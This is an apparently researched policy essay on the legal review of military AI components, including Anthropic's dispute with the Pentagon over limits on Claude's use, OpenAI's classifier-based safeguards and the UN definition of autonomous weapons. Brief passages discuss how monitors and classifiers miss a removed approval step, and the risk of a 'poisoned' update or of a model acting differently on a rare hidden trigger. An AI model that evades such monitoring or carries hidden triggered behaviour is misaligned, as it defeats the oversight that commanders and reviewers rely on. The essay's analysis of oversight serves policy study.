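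### Guidance modules sold on their own

Many of the small drones that attack vehicles in Ukraine were built without the ability to guide themselves. Companies now sell target tracking for the last seconds of flight as a separate kit, a small computer that a workshop connects to the drone's camera and flight controls. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone-software company, announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 of these kits.

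A tracking module has no warhead, and the same kind of tracking could keep a survey drone's camera pointed at a bridge. A reviewer who saw only the module might reasonably class it as a camera accessory. Once a workshop connects it to a drone that carries explosives, the module steers a weapon in the last seconds of flight without human intervention, and even the direct-control test requires intensive review. The soldier or mechanic who makes that connection, and so creates the need for intensive review, may never have heard of Article 36.

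States, rather than the companies that sell the parts, have the duty to review. A state that buys the drone, the module and the explosive from three suppliers may get test results for each part even though nobody has tested them together. A module tuned for a slow drone might overshoot on a fast one, and a camera mounted at a slight angle could shift the aim from a truck to the car beside it. The Belgian view that adding an accessory can make a new review of an existing weapon necessary fits this case well.

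Reviewing every combination of module and drone would be impractical, however. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone. If five modules fit all of them, a single team would need about eight years to review the 2,000 pairs at one working day each. An army could instead test each module on a class of drones with similar speed, steering and cameras, and require a new test only for a drone outside that class.

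A module can also gain functions after it is fitted. Auterion has since marketed software that lets drones with its equipment coordinate an attack as a swarm. A module that an army reviewed as terminal guidance may then help decide which drone attacks which vehicle, with no visible change to the drone.

### Claude and "any lawful use"

A guidance module has one main job, whereas the same language model can summarize reports and rank targets. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national-security customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

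In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

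Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

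Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) describes in its appeal brief. The Pentagon also ordered its components to remove the company's products within 180 days.

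Anthropic's two limits applied to how the model was used, not to the model or its connections. The California court found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, could not read the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a deployed model. A safeguard in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

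Suppose Claude helps prepare a target list in Maven, and a person approves each strike. Anthropic's terms allow this use. If someone then removes the approval step and connects the list to a launcher, the use becomes lethal autonomous warfare. Claude might still receive the same prompts and give the same answers, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing that the use had changed.

A vendor in that position can do little more than ask. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. But the memorandum that justified the supply-chain designation cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic,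 so other vendors may now be slower to ask.

The ban also raised a boundary problem. Government lawyers said that one of the two designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. Claude could therefore write the code for the battery's weapon-assignment tool without counting as a component of the tool. This seems acceptable for safety review as long as reviewers test the finished tool as thoroughly as if people had written it.

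### Two rulings about future versions

Different courts reviewed the two designations and reached different results. On August 27 the California court ruled largely for Anthropic and set aside the designation under the narrower law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" sabotages or subverts a system. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. The court replied that the Pentagon tests each version before use, and that many other software suppliers could also hide something in an update.

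On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. The majority also answered the point that Anthropic has no off-switch. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, it said that the company shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on the use of its product.

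If testers try 1,000 prompts on an updated model and it refuses none, they can be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 0.3% of similar prompts. They would learn much less about a model that behaves differently only when a rare trigger appears, so the appeals court was right that testing leaves some risk. But the government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than other AI models of its kind, so a replacement from another company needs the same tests.

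Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

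### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused, but OpenAI (2026) also announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published clause on weapons is narrower than the red line, because it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not a person's approval of every strike, so the clause may prohibit less than the red line implies.

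OpenAI relies more on technical limits than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment, in which the model runs in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests or answers. The company says this arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines.

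Keeping the model in the cloud restricts where it runs, which rules out some uses. For example, it could not provide terminal guidance to a drone that has lost its data link to jamming. But none of the battery's first four components has to run on the missile, and orchestration software can direct an attack from almost anywhere. A model in the cloud could rank targets, assign weapons and send orders to a hundred drones over a working link.

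The classifiers could catch a user who openly asks the model to control a weapon, but they could not detect a missing approval step from the request alone. A request to rank forty vehicles by military importance reads the same whether an officer will study the answer or a launcher will act on it. To distinguish the two cases, OpenAI would need to know what happens to the answer after it leaves the model.

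OpenAI's part in a Pentagon drone competition raises the same difficulty. The $100 million competition, launched in January 2026, is for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Bloomberg reported in February that some competing teams would use OpenAI's technology only to turn spoken orders into digital instructions, and not to control the drones, handle weapons or choose targets.

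Suppose a commander says "attack the second truck" and the model translates this into an instruction to attack two trucks. The translator has then changed the target without authority to choose one. If the commander must read and confirm the written instruction, a human decision point follows the translation. If the instruction goes straight to the swarm, the unbroken-path test covers the translator, however small its official role.

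| Limit | What it attaches to | Could the vendor verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on two uses | The use | No, because it sees neither the prompts nor what follows |
| OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons | The use | Partly, because classifiers can check requests and answers but not what people or machines do with them |
| OpenAI's cloud-only rule | The component's location, which also restricts its connections | Yes, as long as the model stays on servers where OpenAI runs its safety software |
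| OpenAI's reported role in the swarm contest | The component's task and its connection to the drones | Only if OpenAI can inspect the team's whole system |

### Who decides which lawful uses to allow

The government's case against vendors' limits is worth taking seriously. An elected president directs the armed forces through officers accountable to courts and Congress, while an AI company's managers are unelected. If each supplier of a battery's six components could forbid certain missions, an officer might discover during an attack that the tracker's contract allows something the ranking model's contract prohibits. Commanders also would not want to depend on calling a company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which the Pentagon claimed Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025.

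In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the policy that followed. Horowitz agrees that the chain of command should be responsible for how the military uses AI, and notes that experts from both parties have argued this for years. But he doubts that people will trust this administration to respect the limits on its own power. Nguyen distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do, and wants Congress to settle the second question.

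NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, requires national-security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

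This clause would help reviewers with updates, because a vendor could not replace the image detector with a new version without approval. But an approved update may not have been tested. The memorandum separately calls for rigorous tests of AI systems but doesn't specify which modifications require new ones. The clause also restrains only companies and adversaries, so it doesn't apply if the army itself switches the battery to automatic fire or connects a language model to a launcher.

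The memorandum's effect on limits on use is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads it as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text doesn't mention such limits, and a contractual promise gives a vendor no technical power to prevent use. OpenAI's classifiers could be a bigger problem under the clause, because they may be able to prevent use by blocking requests, and OpenAI updates them itself. The Pentagon might treat its signature on the agreement as approval or demand to approve each update.

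The argument from the chain of command settles who should make the final decision, but a use can be lawful without anyone having tested the model for it. Commanders know the mission and the law, while the developer often knows more about when the model fails. In his emails, Amodei attributed Anthropic's limits partly to what the company knew about Claude's failures, though the company also defended them as a matter of its values. An army that rejects a supplier's values can still want to know why the supplier thinks the product will fail.

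### Which remedies catch which change

Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policymakers look beyond the categories of "weapon" and "decision support" and examine the conditions under which a system works as one or the other, what its hardware and software allow it to do (including any connection to a weapon), and the thresholds for authorizing its actions. Such an examination would have caught the problem with the Patriot, because the examiner would ask about both modes and who may switch between them. It would also show that a guidance module can steer an armed drone. But an examination describes a system at one moment, so there has to be something that triggers a new one.

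A new connection is a good prompt for review. An exempt component would lose its exemption as soon as its output goes to a new recipient, until somebody has reviewed the change. This rule would catch a guidance module when a workshop fits it to a drone, and a repair forecast when the weapon-assignment tool starts to use it. It would miss changes that leave the connections the same, such as the Patriot's switch to auto-fire, where the launcher was already connected, or the retraining of a detector that sends its bounding boxes to the same tracker.

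Interface controls can enforce such rules automatically. The battery's launcher could reject any order that lacks a digital signature, a code that only the approving officer's key can produce for that particular target. It could also check the fingerprint of each component in the chain, a short number calculated from the component's files that changes whenever the files do. A new detector then could not contribute to a strike until reviewers added its fingerprint to the approved list. Changing to automatic fire could require a second key, held by a more senior commander.

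These locks would not stop a soldier from copying a coordinate from an unreviewed chatbot into an approved tool. Cheap drones may have no locks at all, and the workshop that fits the module could probably remove one. Commanders will also want a way to override the locks in an emergency, and somebody should review each override afterwards.

Logs can reveal changes that the locks miss, if they record the mode, the version of each component, the source and destination of each output, and who approved it. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have required some of these records. But logs only help after the event. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, a team that reads the logs once a month might not find a faulty update until it has processed about 10,000 targets.

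| Remedy | A changed setting | An updated model | A part fitted to a new weapon | A general-purpose model with a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and Bruun's examination | Yes, if it covers every mode | Only if somebody repeats it | Only if somebody repeats it | Only if somebody repeats it |
| Review after a new connection | No | No | Yes | Only if the task needs a new connection |
| Interface controls | Yes, if the switch needs a key | Yes, if they check fingerprints | Yes, if the weapon has a lock | Only if the output reaches the weapon without retyping |
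| Logs | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards, if the module keeps any | Afterwards, if they include the prompts |

The last column is the weakest. An analyst who has used a language model to summarize reports can start asking it which building to strike first, without any change to the program, version or connection. To catch this, an army would need to list the approved tasks for each general-purpose model and have someone check a sample of prompts against the list. The government is better placed to do this than the vendor, because the prompts stay on government systems. Claude Gov's risk scores might have helped to choose which prompts to read.

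A vendor's warning could also start a review. If a company states that its model is unreliable for a certain use, the armed forces could still overrule it, but only after they tested the model for that use and a named official signed the result. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have lost the argument over control, but the Pentagon would have had to find out whether the company was right about Claude.

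## Whether decision-support software belongs under international rules on autonomous weapons

Most of the remedies described so far work only if a government decides to adopt them. An international agreement could require them of many governments at once. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in September 2026 they agreed on a working definition. The definition covers the missile battery's image detector if the battery can launch without a person's approval. Should international rules also cover software that only advises people?

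### How the Geneva talks work

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty in force since 1983 that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Each of its five protocols covers a particular kind of weapon. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group open to all the parties did the detailed work. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which meant governments had not agreed whether they were drafting a treaty, a declaration or something else.

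This made the drafting awkward, as a transcript of the September 3 debate shows (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Portugal and France reminded the other delegations that they were not negotiating a treaty.

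The group adopted its report the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text does not reflect all the progress in the talks but is a sufficient foundation for negotiating new law.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under paragraph 25 of the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without intervention by its operator.

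Because the definition refers to a combination, it covers linked components even if they are in different places, but at least one must be a weapon. An image detector or an orchestration program is therefore not an autonomous weapon system by itself, but it can be part of one. The CSIS proposal goes further and would count a program that commands munitions as an autonomous weapon by itself.

It is less clear how closely the parts must be linked. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group, required a "functionally integrated combination". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari explains that, under this wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without it.

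The chair said that "operating together" means much the same and avoids words that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this. In a network, the sensor that finds a target, the program that checks it and the weapon that strikes it may all change from one day to the next. These parts operate together even though no engineer designed that particular combination, so nobody could list in advance which components belong to the weapon system.

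The word "capable" also makes the definition wide. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded the group's understanding that paragraph 25 refers to what a system can do, not what its designers built it for or what it mainly does. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but did not adopt them.

The words about loss of life may not narrow the definition much, even though they seem to limit it to weapons that kill. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) consider the definition far too broad because many systems meant to attack only equipment can also kill people, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town.

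The last phrase, on intervention, matters most for decision support. An officer who must approve a launch clearly intervenes, but if the officer can only cancel it, the missile will fly even if the officer does nothing, so the system is capable of attacking without intervention. A commander who authorized attacks on military trucks last week has not intervened in the choice of any particular truck.

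The chair's explanation supports that last point. A system still falls within the definition if people specify only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in it to attack. It falls outside the definition if the people responsible for an attack have identified a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, so the UN text probably has the same problem of how to apply it once the formation scatters.

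### The missile battery under the UN definition

The result depends on the battery's settings as well as on how the army uses it.

| How the battery works | Is it a lethal autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|
| An officer must approve each launch, and the equipment has no other mode | No |
| An officer approves each launch, but a menu setting allows automatic fire | Yes, on the chair's reading |
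| The missile launches unless the officer cancels | Yes |
| Nobody approves or cancels | Yes |

In the last three cases, the image detector, tracker, target-ranking model, weapon-assignment tool and terminal guidance all belong to the system, along with the launcher and missile. Like the weather station, the maintenance predictor would have been outside the system under the earlier draft, because the battery can fire without a repair forecast. Under the adopted wording, someone could argue that it is part of the system once the weapon-assignment tool reads its forecasts.

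In the second row, the UN definition is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, under which the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends a weapon to work. Under the UN definition, an army could not exclude the battery by promising to leave the automatic setting off; it would have to remove the setting. But the definition doesn't specify how much work it can take to add a capability before a system no longer counts as having it. If a battery counts as capable of automatic fire because a technician could add it in an afternoon, the definition would cover a great deal of modern equipment. If it doesn't count, an army could keep the battery outside the definition by storing the missing software on a separate disk.

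Under the definition in the first row, it makes no difference how carefully the officer reviews each target. Software that proposes 1,000 targets a day to officers who approve nearly all of them in seconds is outside the definition, as long as no missile is fired before the officer approves. Lavender and Maven would also be outside it if the accounts in which people make the final decision are correct.

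Sari points out that the definition, read literally, might make equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare part of a weapon system, merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to conduct a legal review of that equipment under Article 36. This could make a big difference to weather stations but little to the image detector, which lawyers such as Buchan would review anyway.

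For now, the definition creates no duties. Türkiye stated for the record that the report's passage on legal reviews applies to each state only within its existing obligations. Like the United States, Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so under its interpretation the text does not require it to review anything new.

### Three ways to deal with decision support

Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could include decision-support software in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach to it. They think the two kinds of system are both similar enough and different enough to justify any of these policies, so the choice depends on what governments and institutions are willing to do.

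The best argument for including decision support in the weapons talks is that a rule limited to autonomous weapons is easy to avoid. An army could stay outside the rule by keeping an officer who approves everything the software recommends, with much the same effect on civilians. The diplomats in Geneva have also spent years on questions that targeting software raises, such as how far a person may rely on a machine to comply with the law and who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

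Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, comes closest to this position. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, spoke in November of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". The phrase includes targeting software in autonomous weapons technology, although the campaign's main demand is still a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Adding decision support would also complicate a text that took years to agree. Its definition does not mention AI, and Nigeria's delegation praised it as technologically neutral, according to a UN transcript. Targeting software is harder to define in that way. Negotiators would have to decide whether to cover only AI or also the simple formulas that armies have used for decades. Any government in the forum that disliked the wider subject could block the whole text.

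A separate process could address problems that hardly arise with a missile that finds its own target. Governments could discuss how many targets an hour one officer may approve, whether software must show the age of its data, or whether armies should keep records of rejected proposals. They could also bring in human rights law, since targeting software may use large amounts of personal data long before an attack. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that governments consider whether they need such a process, and suggest that it build on lessons from the weapons talks.

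The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has addressed autonomous weapons and military AI more generally in partly separate documents. It gave the UN secretary-general its views on military AI in April 2025, and in August 2026 it listed the elements it wants in a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). This division would suit separate talks on the two subjects, but it does not amount to a request for them. The ICRC also sees a connection between the subjects, warning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that AI in targeting, together with swarms and looser restrictions on where armies use autonomous weapons, could erode existing legal limits.

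The main difficulty with a separate process for decision-support software is that it would need money, diplomats and a mandate, and the governments that resist rules for autonomous weapons would have a say in it too. Small countries with two or three people in Geneva may not be able to follow another set of meetings.

The case against special rules for decision-support software is that existing duties to verify targets and review new means of warfare apply whatever tools an army uses. A rule about software could also fail to address the cause of a bad strike. If the school in Minab was hit because nobody had updated a database, the same mistake could have happened with paper files.

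Türkiye told the expert group that references to human judgment and control create no new standards beyond existing law, and that the talks should not lead to a binding agreement. Since it wants no new law for weapons that fire without approval, it is unlikely to want one for decision-support software, whose output a person has to approve. The United States has likewise preferred voluntary commitments on military AI.

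However, few countries are known to review new weapons under existing law, and many of those that do may not include targeting software. If decision-support software is left to existing law, only governments that read that law broadly will review it.

### Forums that cover military AI beyond weapons

Blanchard and Bruun identify three other processes that already deal with military AI in general: the UN General Assembly's First Committee, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and a US-led Political Declaration. Each has produced a text that covers decision support, at least in principle.

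| Text | What it asks of states | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | To respect international law when they use military AI, and to send the secretary-general their views, especially on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons | No |
| REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | To keep people responsible and accountable, with appropriate human involvement in the use of force | No |
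| *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, November 2023 | To take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems rigorously and train users to avoid automation bias | No |

The Political Declaration comes closest to requiring review of components. It applies to military AI generally, so it would cover all six of the battery's components. The image detector may well count as a high-consequence use, which senior officials should oversee even with the approving officer in place. The Pentagon's directive does not require that much. But the declaration mentions legal review only as one example of a suitable step, and it is not legally binding, so a government that endorses it and then reviews nothing breaks only a political commitment.

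The General Assembly's resolution divides the subject oddly, because it focuses on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The image detector would fall to the General Assembly while the officer is in place, and to the weapons talks once the officer is gone. Someone would have to make sure that neither group of diplomats assumed the other was handling it.

*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes how recent UN discussions have added a new forum on the governance of military AI. Further talks could help governments compare how they review targeting software, which few have explained in public. Talks that end in voluntary texts are also easier to join, so they may include governments that would never sign a treaty.

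### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that states negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted a draft by 2027, after twenty-five days of talks. On October 29, a General Assembly resolution had won the backing of 163 countries, which Løvold presents as a sign of wide support for international controls.

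Support for a treaty was broad at the conference too. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts measure slightly different things, so they don't prove that 28 governments changed their minds. Some of the 98 may not be parties to the convention, but a clear majority of its 128 parties appear to have wanted binding rules. On November 18 the ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

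The week of talks described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A new draft on Friday proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Ninety minutes later, the references to negotiation and to prohibitions and restrictions were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

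Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow that would let it accept any negotiations. The American role is less precisely documented. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both weakened the text, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to both. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, which may explain the harsh verdict on the result, but the successive drafts show that the text became weaker.

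The expert group now has until 2028 to work on the text. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the conference asked the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Since the group works by consensus, either Russia or the United States could block a recommendation to make it binding.

The mandate concerns autonomous weapons, and its reported terms do not mention decision support. Targeting software is relevant only as a possible component of such a weapon. The mandate is vague enough that a government could propose a section on advisory software, but other governments could block it as easily as they blocked the word "negotiate".

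Governments that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as many did with landmines in 1997. They could then include decision support without Russia's consent. But neither Russia nor the United States joined the landmine treaty, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on targeting software, it would not cover Maven.

### One definition for a ban and another for a review

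The question is difficult partly because governments want one definition to serve several purposes. Lundgren and Wood argue that a definition of a man-made thing should be judged by how well it serves a purpose. For example, a geneticist and a hunter can both define a yellow Labrador correctly and have little use for each other's definition. Lundgren and Wood propose a basic definition of autonomous weapons, to which people add terms for the type of target, the setting or whatever else matters to the task. They deliberately take no position on which weapons should be legal.

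A ban on a type of weapon needs a narrow definition, but a duty to review can use a wide one, because including a system by mistake does less harm. If governments banned everything within the UN definition, the ban could cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles, since its debris can kill people. Sailors might die without that gun. If the same definition only triggered a review, the navy would lose some staff time on a gun it ought to test anyway.

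A definition can also be too narrow for its purpose. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop them. Lundgren and Wood think this definition served a political aim. If Britain had used it to decide which systems to review, the missile battery could have operated without its officer and still not counted as autonomous.

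This reasoning doesn't apply to bans on a particular use, such as those in Senator Schiff's bill, because the forbidden act is itself narrow. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons can safely cover every program, so it doesn't need the very careful definition that a ban on armies owning a certain class of AI would.

The expert group's text could accommodate more than one definition. Switzerland told the group that it wanted to keep a "two-tier approach", with clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. A duty to review could be added with a wider scope than either:

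| Rule | What it would cover | Image detector, with the approving officer | Image detector, without the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A narrow class, such as autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can control | No | Only if the battery falls into that class |
| Limits on use | Systems that meet the UN definition | No, unless the battery has an automatic mode | Yes |
| Duty to review | Any component whose output feeds into a decision to attack | Yes | Yes |

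Governments may suspect that a wide list of things to review will later become a list of things to ban. Türkiye put on record that it regards the UN definition as descriptive and that the definition does not prejudge future understandings. Stating that the scope of the review duty has no bearing on the ban might reassure such governments, though probably not those that object to any new duties. Additional Protocol I already allows its parties to apply the wide definition in their own Article 36 reviews, so they don't need to wait for these governments to agree.
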